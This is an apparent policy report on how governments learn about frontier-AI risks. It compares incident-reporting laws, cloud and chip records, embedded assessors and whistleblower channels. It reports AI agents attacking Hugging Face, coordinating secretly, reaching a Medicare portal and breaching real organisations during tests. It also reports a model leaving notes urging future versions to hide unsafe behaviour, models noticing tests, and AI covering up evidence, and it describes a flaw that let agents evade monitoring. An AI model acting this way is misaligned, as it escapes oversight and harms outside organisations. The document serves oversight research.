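| Main contents | Training, security, test results | Safety framework, risk assessments, incident summary | As California, plus owners and contacts | As New York, plus audit findings | Proof of reaching the threshold, risk assessments, incident causes and remedies |
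| Incident deadline | None | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Commerce Department | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | AI Office of the European Commission |
| Power to check | Follow-up questions, in the proposed rule | No inspection power in the act | Power to add reporting rules | Yearly outside audit | Requests for information, access to models |
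| Maximum penalty | $10,000 fine or a year in prison | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

All three states also give companies 24 hours to report an incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A company can report it to the police or another suitable authority.

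Every developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP must report critical safety incidents, whatever its revenue. The penalty clauses in all three laws, however, apply only to large developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold. An investor-funded laboratory with such a model but few sales must therefore report incidents, yet faces no fine under these laws if it fails to.

The fines are also small for the companies that do face them. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue takes in $1 million in less than 18 hours. A European fine for a company with €20 billion in turnover could reach €600 million. The largest state fine would still hurt a company's reputation, but it probably wouldn't persuade a company to report something that could stop a product launch.

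California relies heavily on what companies choose to tell it. SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't let the Office of Emergency Services enter a laboratory or demand its logs. Illinois will require an independent auditor, with access to unredacted documents, to check compliance with the section of its law on safety frameworks and risk summaries. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so a company that failed to report one could still pass its audit, unless the auditor found the fault in its procedures for identifying incidents.

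New York's office has the most freedom to fix such problems because it can consider additional reporting requirements, including requirements to provide information after an incident. It will also charge the large developers for its running costs, so its budget won't depend entirely on the legislature.

From January 2027, a single incident could require four filings, one each in California and New York and two in Illinois. This adds little to the costs estimated earlier, since the filings are nearly identical. The bigger risk is that each agency assumes another is handling the incident. The states can pass reports on to other authorities, and each law lets a company follow an equivalent federal rule instead if the state has approved that rule.

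The public learns much less, because all three states exempt incident reports from public records requests and will publish only anonymised yearly totals. Publication begins in January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. An incident in early January 2027 might not appear in California's figures for almost a year.

### Which duties apply before release

The table separates training from internal deployment because several duties cover only one of them.

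| Duty | During training | During internal deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Training notice under Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Yes | Only indirectly, through test results |
| State safety frameworks | Partly, through rules on securing unreleased weights | Yes |
| State quarterly risk summaries | No | Yes |
| State incident reports | Apparently only once the model has passed 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |
| State transparency reports | No | No |
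| EU notice that a model has reached the threshold | Yes, once the company knows that it will | Yes |
| EU incident reports | Doubtful | Probably |

A transparency report required by state law describes a model's uses, restrictions and, for large developers, risk assessments. The company must publish it when it deploys the model, which the laws define as making the model available to a third party. Lending a model to outside testers doesn't count as deployment. A company that never releases its most capable model therefore never has to publish a report on it.

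The main state requirement covering internal deployment is that large developers send the state a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their own use of frontier models. Officials could therefore learn about a model months before its release. However, the company carries out the assessment and writes the summary itself. In California it may also choose another reasonable schedule, while in New York and Illinois the agency must agree to a different schedule. None of the laws requires companies to report the figures in the sample set of indicators, such as the share of research that AI leads.

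The incident rules may not cover events that happen before a model's training passes 10²⁶ FLOP. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past that amount, but the states define a frontier model as one already trained with more than that. If a model escaped when its training was 60 per cent complete, at 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the company could argue that it had no frontier model yet and nothing to report. Lawmakers could close this gap by including models still in training. They have already closed a similar one by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, as well as the original run.

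None of the state laws requires notice before a training run begins, which is the first trigger in the sample set of indicators. European law comes closer, because a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, according to the European Commission's *Article 52*. The duty applies even before a company reaches the threshold because companies allocate computing resources in advance, according to *Recital 112*, the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the Act's explanatory text. A company that reserves enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the European threshold, will find it hard to claim that it didn't expect to reach the threshold.

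However, a clause reproduced by Osborne Clarke (2026) excludes research, testing and development on AI models before they go on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before that point. On a strict reading, a company could notify the Commission of a large model and then owe it no incident reports until the model's release.

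The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) narrows this gap. It explains when a model used inside a company counts as being on the market, and the exception for purely internal uses doesn't cover models with systemic risk. A frontier model that already writes code for the company's products is therefore probably covered, but one that researchers are still testing probably isn't. A company could spend months gradually moving a model from testing into everyday use.

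*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out one way for companies to meet the EU AI Act's requirements on safety and security. The code is voluntary, and a company that doesn't sign it may show by other means that it complies with the Act. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes a safety report that a company under the code must give the AI Office before putting a model on the market. The code's commitments on reporting serious incidents cover the model's whole lifecycle, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

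The Commission can check some of this. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). None of the American state laws compared here grants powers this broad.

### Which events count as incidents

The three states use nearly the same definition of a critical safety incident. It covers four kinds of event:

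- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, resulting in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model causing death or injury;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The second kind is narrower than it sounds, because a catastrophic risk means one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If a model broke into three companies and caused $400 million of damage at each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but the developer could treat each break-in as a separate event below the limit. Under the first kind, a developer would also not have to report the theft of a complete set of frontier weights unless somebody got hurt.

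Only the fourth kind can catch a problem before serious harm occurs. It doesn't apply when the model deceives its developer in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. This exception is sensible because testers try to provoke deception every day, and they don't need to report each success. But the developer is the first to judge whether the model's behaviour was deceptive and whether it shows a greater risk, and a company under commercial pressure can answer no to either question without obviously lying.

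*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites Gomez and colleagues' comparison of SB 53 with the European law. Gomez and colleagues found no duty to report near misses, no way to add up related incidents that are individually too small, and no way to escalate an incident because its harm would be irreversible. All three would matter for early warning. For instance, a stolen model may do no damage for months, but nobody can take back every copy.

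The European code covers more events. According to BCLP, companies must report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. Future of Life Institute (2025) adds that they must send updates every four weeks until they resolve the incident, then a final report within 60 days. They must also look for incidents in news stories, research papers and public databases, and give users a clear way to report problems, which is useful because outsiders sometimes notice them first.

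Most other countries have no comparable rules. Schwab and colleagues examined twenty jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, including the European Union, and found that only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction required model developers to evaluate their models. Many duties to report incidents came from older rules and fell on companies that use AI. These companies may know that a product misbehaved but not what happened during its training.

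Ziosi and colleagues expect incidents to become more frequent and consequential, and say California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious ones. They defend the law as a first step that gathers evidence for later policy. That is fair for a new field, but the law's narrow definition of an incident could leave California with too few reports to learn from. For example, the first yearly summaries might list no incidents in a year when newspapers described several.

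### Voluntary testing and the White House accord

The federal government still relies on agreements that companies can leave. In May 2026, CAISI, the government's testing centre, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with Anthropic and OpenAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). The agreements let government experts test models, mainly for national security risks such as hacking and biological weapons.

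CAISI's staff choose the questions, so these tests can reveal things that no company would volunteer in a written report. But a test covers only one model at one time. The agreements never required incident reports, so a company that reports no incidents for six months hasn't broken its agreement. Hatheway instead questions the centre's independence, because it works through voluntary agreements and calls itself the industry's "primary point of contact" in government.

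At the time, the White House was considering an executive order to give officials early access to new models. According to Hatheway, *The New York Times* reported that a review wouldn't necessarily block a release. Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight* reports that Trump cancelled the vetting plan days before the Illinois bill advanced.

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (September 2026) described it as a promise to "self-police". The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

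The accord could still improve reporting inside companies. A board that hears directly from an auditor has less excuse for not knowing about a dangerous project. Officials would benefit only if the auditor or the board told them about the findings, which a law can require but a board's own rules usually don't. The accord also includes Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, but a promise about internal controls doesn't oblige the company to report who buys them.

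### Reports from cloud companies and chip sellers

If a developer reports a training run of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP but its cloud company has billed it for enough chip time to perform 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, an official has good reason to ask about the difference.

Customer checks at a cloud company would work much like those at a bank. The company would identify each customer and its owners, record how much computing the customer rents, and report use above a threshold. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on H100 chips at one-third utilisation takes about 83 million chip-hours, which would cost about $167 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. The provider would notice a purchase that large, and could report the amount of computing without reading the customer's code.

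A customer could try to hide a run by splitting it among five providers, each supplying about 17 million chip-hours. This is awkward today because chips in different data centres exchange data slowly, but the methods are improving. To catch it, one body would have to receive reports from all the providers and look for accounts with a common owner. It would also need a reporting threshold well below 83 million hours, perhaps 5 million, which would cover many ordinary customers.

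In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify their foreign customers' identities and to report any who trained large models that could help with malicious hacking. The department hadn't issued a final rule by January 2025, when Trump revoked the order that had told it to require the reports on AI training. The proposal covered only foreign customers, so providers wouldn't have had to report on American companies that rented their computers.

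California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have imposed a broader duty. It would have required operators of large computing clusters to record the identity of customers renting enough capacity to train a model covered by the bill, and to assess whether those customers intended to train one. The three state laws enacted so far place no duties on cloud companies, and the European rules on general-purpose models apply to the models' providers.

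The United States already requires exporters to get a licence before sending the most advanced AI chips to China and certain other destinations, and to keep records of their transactions. The government can therefore learn the declared buyer of many exported chips. But a sale from an American supplier to an American data centre needs no export licence, even if the buyer is a new company with no obvious product.

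Resale also makes the export records less reliable, because an approved buyer can resell a chip to a company that ships it to another country. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of verifying their location. Exporters would also have to report evidence of diversion. These measures would help to find a hidden data centre abroad.

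Domestic chip reporting would still fill an important gap, because developers that own their data centres have no cloud provider to report on them. A register of large chip purchases could identify these data centres with paperwork from a dozen manufacturers, far less than a register of researchers would require. But neither cloud nor chip records would reveal research done on a handful of chips.

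### How long disclosure took in 2026

Real events tested the rules in the summer of 2026. Only California's law and the European one were in force, so the New York and Illinois deadlines did not apply, though they might next time.

| Event | When it happened | Who first disclosed it | When the developer knew | When authorities or the public heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11 to 13 July | Hugging Face | 20 July | Public on 16 July, without OpenAI's part |
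| AI agent gains access to a Medicare portal | 18 June | The developer | By 10 September | Government on 10 September |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations during tests | From April | Anthropic | By 30 July | Public on 30 July |

#### Hugging Face

Hugging Face disclosed the attack four days before OpenAI concluded that its own agents had probably carried it out. The dates come from *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August 2026 after publishing an account of the incident in July.

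A reporting deadline could have saved very little time here. If the attack had counted as a critical safety incident, OpenAI's deadline would have been 23 July in New York and 4 August in California. The longer delay, seven days from the end of the attack, came before OpenAI knew it had anything to report. No present reporting duty clearly addresses that delay. To shorten it, a company would have to monitor its agents' outgoing connections and investigate unexplained ones the same day.

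New York's new list of contacts might help. Each large developer must name three people, including one responsible for receiving the state's enquiries. If a victim reported an attack that looked like the work of AI agents, an official could call every listed company the same day and ask it to check its test systems. California also lets the public report critical safety incidents, so a victim doesn't have to wait for the developer to report one.

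It is unclear whether SB 53 required a report. IFP's view that neither state law would have required disclosure fits the high thresholds for death and damage. But METR found, in an investigation published in August 2026, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned board. If this secret coordination amounted to deceiving OpenAI to get around its controls, the exception for tests designed to elicit deception might not apply, because OpenAI had designed the evaluation to test hacking. Even then, SB 53 would have required a report only if OpenAI judged that the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

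#### Medicare

OpenAI's agents also probed US government sites during the summer, as the Associated Press reported in September 2026. On 18 June, an agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older Americans. The government received notice on 10 September, 84 days later.

California's SB 53 probably wouldn't have shortened this delay, and neither would New York's or Illinois's law. Unauthorised access to a portal, without death, injury or enormous financial loss, doesn't meet the states' legal definition unless the agent also deceived its developer in the way the law describes. A firm deadline that covered such events could make a large difference, depending on when the developer found out. If the developer had known on the first day and the event had met the definition, SB 53 would have required a report by 3 July, 69 days sooner. A 72-hour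 rule would have required one by 21 June, 81 days sooner.

The quarterly summaries are not a dependable alternative. If the developer had mentioned the access in a summary sent on 30 June, California would have heard after 12 days. If it had missed that date, the next summary would have been due on 30 September, 20 days after the government actually received notice.

#### Breaches during testing

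Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured evaluations, Anadolu Agency reported the next day. The earliest of these evaluations took place in April, three to four months before the disclosure. A 72-hour reporting deadline would have shortened only the part of that delay after Anthropic had reason to believe that a breach had occurred. Requiring companies to check after every cyber evaluation that the model had contacted only its assigned targets would help shorten the rest.

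These cases show that a model in a badly configured test can break into a real company just as a released one can. This is a problem for rules that assume a model can safely be ignored during testing. Government testers face the same hazard. Schwab and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions across ten of its own evaluation runs. The state laws make developers responsible for reporting, so an outside tester might discover an incident and have no obligation under them to tell anyone.

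A simpler rule would require a developer to report any case in which its AI system gains unauthorised access to a computer outside the company, regardless of the damage. The report would be due within 72 hours of a reasonable belief that the access happened. This rule would cover all three rows of the table. It should apply to unreleased models and to tests, and outside testers should have the same duty. Engineers could apply it without estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

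The new rule would produce more reports, including some about trivial connections that an agent made by mistake. The AI Incident Database, which collects public reports of harm from all kinds of AI, recorded 362 incidents in 2025, according to Schwab and colleagues. Even if frontier developers alone filed that many reports under the new rule, the monitoring body would receive about one a day. A staff of 184 could handle that if most of the reports were short.

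## Assessors inside companies, and whistleblowers

A company can report an incident only after somebody there notices it, and the company writes the report itself. A monitoring body can learn more from people inside the company. An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who has nearly the same access as an employee and can test systems, read records and question staff. A whistleblower is usually an employee who tells an authority something the company would rather keep private.

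### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have mostly tested finished models over the internet shortly before release, giving them tasks and studying what they do. Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests AI systems for deception, argues that such tests can't adequately assess "scheming", in which a model appears to follow instructions while secretly pursuing another goal.

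Scheming may leave clearer traces during training than afterwards. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training proceeds. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) draws on Apollo's work to explain that a model may scheme more as training goes on and then learn to describe its reasoning in innocent terms, so testing only the last checkpoint might reveal nothing wrong. In a related case, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes during training that advised its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users.

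Models may also get better at recognising tests as training goes on, which makes clean results less reassuring. During one stage of training, the rate at which OpenAI's o3 model remarked that it was being tested rose from 2 per cent to more than 20 per cent. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators therefore need deeper access, so that they can assess the training run as well as the model. They would examine checkpoints, the tasks and rewards used in training, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

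The Hugging Face attack supports Apollo's argument in two ways. It happened during safety testing, as Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) points out, so an evaluation just before release would have come too late. The motive also seems to have come from training. METR found that one of the agents' main motivations was to understand how the test's scoring software worked, and Charnock and colleagues connect this with o3, which became more inclined to seek reward as its training progressed. An assessor who compared checkpoints might have seen the same tendency grow in the later models, though nobody can show that this would have predicted an attack.

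A later result is more direct evidence. Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a reward-seeking model called Hacker-Opus, but the same checkpoint readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack.

Examining a company's internal systems can reveal faults that testing its models would not. A METR employee who examined Anthropic's internal monitoring found that changing a single software setting made the system misclassify an AI agent's activity, which would then probably escape monitoring. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure.

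### How an embedded assessment works

Charnock and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, divide the design of an assessment into seven questions.

| Question | Main options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| What do assessors examine? | Anything from agent monitoring to the security of model weights | At least the monitoring of internal AI agents, the limits on what agents can do, and whether models behave as intended |
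| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers |
| How long do they stay? | Fixed period, until the work is done, continuously | Continuously |
| When do they investigate? | When the company chooses, on a schedule, after certain events, unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or big changes; scheduled reviews where assessors can't stay continuously |
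| What terms apply? | Rules on access, security, independence and legal protection | Agree all of these before starting |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that a review took place, a summary, a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Who hears about a serious finding? | Nobody in particular, a senior employee, the board, the government | A named senior employee, then the board; the government in a later stage |

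Assessors need several sources so that they can check each against the others. An engineer might say that software reviews every action an agent takes, and an assessor with access to the system can then check whether it does. If the company refuses a request for more information, it should give the assessor a specific reason.

Keeping an assessor inside a company costs more than a short visit, but internal systems change so often that the report from a short visit may soon be out of date. An assessor who stays can also check whether a repair still works two months later. However, an assessor who shares an office with the staff for a year may become reluctant to embarrass them. Charnock et al. suggest that the assessor's colleagues outside the company review the findings from time to time.

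Companies worry that assessors will carry away trade secrets. They can give assessors company laptops, record what they open and stop copies from leaving the site. They can also require assessors to wait before joining a competitor, just as certain senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined. An assessor under these terms may be a smaller risk than an ordinary engineer, who can often move directly to a rival.

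Under the recommended terms, a company could remove sensitive details from a report but not findings that merely make it look bad. The assessor would keep editorial control and say whether the removed material affected the conclusions.

For a government that wants early warning, escalation is the weakest part of the plan. An assessor who found a serious danger would first tell the company's head of safety, then its board. Officials might read about it up to three months later, with the most useful details removed. Charnock and colleagues leave reports to government for a later stage because companies might not volunteer for assessments if the findings could go directly to a regulator. Legislators could solve this by giving outside assessors the same legal duty to report incidents that developers have, since a company couldn't negotiate its way out of that duty.

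#### Testing claims instead of areas

Apollo uses a narrower design in its pilot assessment at OpenAI. It tests four claims, quoted by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

- training did not give models an incentive to subvert their safeguards;
- demanding tests do not provoke them into subversion;
- they have not attempted it during internal use;
- the company could detect the reasoning behind it.

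Readers can judge an assessment of a claim more easily than a general review of "alignment", because a claim can turn out to be false. The claims also depend on each other. If a model could plan subversion without leaving readable reasoning, finding no such plans in its records would prove much less.

But an assessor who tests four claims may learn nothing about a danger outside those claims, such as poor protection for model weights. UA.News reports that Apollo's access covers only the agreed claims, particular models and particular periods. Charnock and colleagues prefer to give assessors relevant information by default, so that they can follow up surprises. A company could do both, using fixed claims for regular reports and giving assessors time and access to investigate anything else that worries them.

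#### Who pays the assessor

An assessor who depends on a company for next year's contract has a reason to write a lenient report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture directly for its assessments, while non-profit assessors would use their own money. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might still do honest work, but outsiders would have trouble telling whether it had.

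Donations avoid that conflict. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. At IFP's price of $457,000 per staff member, six assessors at each of the twelve companies in the narrow scheme would cost about $33 million a year. METR's commitments would pay for a little over two years of this if METR spent the money on nothing else. Donors may lose interest, though, and their money doesn't stop a company from choosing its own assessor.

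Legislators could charge developers a fee and let a public body choose the assessors. New York already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running its new AI office, so a state could collect the fee without creating a new kind of tax.

### What companies had agreed by November 2026

Embedded assessment began on a small scale. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. One was a bug that left some agents unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within a day of learning about it.

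The second assessment followed the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, spent six days at OpenAI instead of the two they had planned. They couldn't question the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They also had so much material that they gave a lot of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. In October METR published the results of another three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which two outsiders found several new weaknesses in its monitoring.

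Outsiders have therefore found new faults in both exercises that attacked a company's monitoring, which is good evidence that companies miss faults in their own systems. It is too early to know whether finding these faults prevents incidents.

In September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised assessors employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that in the negotiations that followed, both companies sought significant control over what assessors could publish because they feared losing trade secrets. Anthropic later became more flexible and in October gave six METR employees laptops, desks and broad access.

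On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Goodfire and Transluce in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the terms of its four-month stay. The table compares the broadest arrangement at Anthropic with Apollo's at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six | Six |
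| Length | Anthropic has promised ongoing access | Four months |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Four claims about subversion |
| Information | Roughly what the company's risk assessors see | Selected models, checkpoints, code, data and monitoring records |
| Withheld | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material that OpenAI considers impractical or unsafe to share, or valuable intellectual property |
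| Staff | Anthropic encourages employees to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Employees whom OpenAI has approved; Apollo may suggest others |
| Publication | No veto; narrow redactions that METR may publicly dispute | Two reports; OpenAI may remove confidential evidence, and Apollo may explain the effect |

Anthropic's other assessors have less freedom than METR. The company is creating three tiers of access, and only METR has reached the top one. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs permission to publish.

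OpenAI's other agreements also differ from Apollo's. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding success. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish its discoveries.

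Critics think OpenAI has broken its promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who says that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Assessors can ask to speak to more people.

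Thezvi welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but denies that it meets the September pledge. That seems fair. Apollo's right to describe what it couldn't examine is valuable because it lets readers tell a clean result from an incomplete one. But the rule on employee conversations is a serious flaw. Apollo can't publish what it learns from them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, and an employee's warning may be the only evidence of a problem until somebody searches the right records.

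### Voluntary guests, resident inspectors and rival states

Apart from how much assessors can see, it matters who sends them and who can make them leave.

When assessment is voluntary, a company can refuse an assessor, choose a lenient one, or direct attention to the departments with the fewest problems. Even a willing company may admit too few assessors or give them too little access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell objects that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He says they would spend most of their time keeping up with documents and leave much of the company unexamined.

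Supporters can reply that a single person found faults in three weeks. A company that ends an assessment early, or refuses one that its competitors accept, also gives officials a reason to ask questions. This answer works fairly well for companies that care about their reputation. Voluntary assessments also have the advantage of already taking place, but they can't help much with a company that never joins.

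#### Government inspectors who stay

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. Federal regulations require the operator to give them a rent-free office and the same immediate access to the plant as regular employees. The operator may not warn staff that an inspector is coming unless the inspector asks. Inspectors walk through the plant, watch tests, read maintenance records and report to the commission, which can order changes. The commission limits how long an inspector stays at one site, to reduce the risk that the inspector will grow too friendly with the operator.

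UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* notes that Anthropic compares METR's role to that of resident examiners in large banks. The legal difference is considerable, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access, whereas a bank can't remove its examiners.

Two inspectors at each of the 36 sites in the narrow scheme would take up 72 of the 184 staff in IFP's proposal. Data centres probably need fewer inspectors than laboratories, which would leave more for the offices where researchers make decisions.

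Inspectors stationed at a site can still miss serious problems. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten a large cavity into the steel lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. The damage had developed over years while resident inspectors worked at the plant. Inspectors at AI companies would have a harder job. Nuclear inspectors check a mature technology against detailed rules, and no comparable rules exist for frontier AI. A government would also struggle to hire inspectors who understood what they saw.

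These are good reasons to expect modest results at first, but inspectors would still be useful. They could start by checking whether a company keeps its own promises and reports its figures honestly, which doesn't require a complete theory of safe AI. They could also bring in specialists from METR or Apollo for difficult tests. The inspectors would add the legal power to enter the company, see the original records and tell the government the same day.

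#### Whole-Lab Inspection

The most intrusive proposal would let the United States and China inspect each other's developers. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) calls this Whole-Lab Inspection. The inspections would verify compliance with an agreement to slow AI development, which might, for example, ban research that AI systems conduct autonomously.

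Inspectors from both countries would work beside employees and have read-only access to almost everything, including company messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Companies already collect most of this information, and some record what employees type. (The section on researchers' rights discusses monitoring of staff devices.) Inspectors could first check whether the jobs using the most compute were forbidden research. They could also use AI systems to search the remaining records for suspicious work.

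The plan needs no new technology, unlike proposals for tamper-proof monitoring devices on chips. But it would give a rival state the code and methods of every inspected company. AI Frontiers argues that states can already steal these secrets through hackers and bribed employees, so inspections would change little.

That answer overlooks how much harder it is to steal part of a company's research, at some risk of discovery, than to read all of it with authorized access. Companies are also trying to improve their security. AI Frontiers also cites the American and Russian inspectors who counted each other's nuclear warheads. Those inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build better ones, but reading a company's code may well teach an inspector how to train a better model. The section on commercial secrets covers managed access, a way of trying to answer an inspector's question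 without revealing everything else.

Inspectors would also miss any laboratory that a state had hidden. AI Frontiers proposes looking for such laboratories mainly through chip accounting, but as explained earlier, even a 1 per cent gap in the accounts could hide enough chips for a frontier training run.

A government could adopt the more practical part of the idea on its own, by giving its inspectors read-only access to logs and compute records at domestic companies. They would need protection against false records, because inspectors who rely only on logs that an AI agent can edit may miss what the agent has changed or removed. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of their misbehaviour, and urged companies to protect their monitoring tools like critical security systems.

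### How a whistleblower channel works

Employees can often see a problem before an inspector knows which records to check. A whistleblower channel gives them somewhere to report it and some protection afterwards. Its designers have to decide whom to protect, what people may disclose, whether they can stay anonymous and whether to reward them.

The best-known reward programme belongs to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces the laws on shares and other investments. Congress created the programme in 2010. The table compares it with the main provisions for AI in California and the European Union.

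| | SEC programme | California SB 53 | EU AI Act and whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it protects | Employees who report to the SEC; other people can also earn awards | Employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | Workers in a broad sense, including contractors and former staff |
| What they may disclose | Possible breaches of securities law | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | Breaches of the AI Act |
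| Who receives it | The SEC | The state Attorney General, federal authorities, certain managers and colleagues | The company, national authorities or the EU's AI Office |
| Anonymity | Yes, through a lawyer | Large developers must run an anonymous internal channel | The AI Office accepts anonymous reports |
| Reward | 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million | None | None |

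California's protection is narrow. It covers safety researchers, but an engineer who comes across the same danger while repairing a database may have to rely on general employment law. An embedded assessor probably isn't covered either, because the assessor works for someone else. Charnock and colleagues want assessment agreements to protect assessors from retaliation by the developer and by their own employer.

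A Senate bill introduced in May 2025, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would protect employees and contractors throughout the United States who report serious dangers to public safety or breaches of federal law. Most frontier research is legal, however worrying it may be, so a channel that accepts only reports of lawbreaking will miss many of the projects that a monitoring body wants to find.

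Anonymity encourages people to come forward but makes their reports harder to check. The SEC sensibly lets whistleblowers report through a lawyer, who passes on its questions, and they reveal their names only to collect an award. Anonymity offers less protection on a team of five, where a manager can often guess who knew a particular fact.

#### Would rewards work for AI?

In fiscal 2024 the SEC awarded about $255 million to 47 whistleblowers. It received roughly 25,000 tips that year, more than 14,000 of them from two people. Even without those, it received more than 200 tips for every person who won an award. The comparison is rough because awards usually come years after the tips, but an AI whistleblower channel would need enough staff to sort through many weak reports.

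If California applied the SEC's formula to its AI fines, which are capped at $1 million per violation, a whistleblower would receive at most $100,000 to $300,000 for each violation. That is little compensation for risking a career in a field where companies pay researchers far more. A single fine wouldn't qualify for an award under the SEC's rule, which requires penalties above $1 million. If the European Union used the same formula, a fine of €600 million would produce an award of between €60 million and €180 million.

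A whistleblower paid a percentage of the fine also gets nothing when a warning prevents harm and no fine follows. A monitoring body could instead pay a fixed award for information that led it to a confirmed danger. The award should be large enough to replace a few years' salary and be paid even if the company broke no law.

Some people fear that rewards encourage employees to bypass their managers, who could fix a problem sooner. The SEC reduces this incentive by letting employees who report internally first use that date for an award claim, provided they go to the SEC within 120 days. For a dangerous AI model, 120 days could be much too long, so a similar rule for AI might allow a week.

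The SEC also bars companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting it. In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's staff agreements did this. OpenAI said its policies protected employees' right to make disclosures.

### Vladimir Pasechnik and the hidden weapons programme

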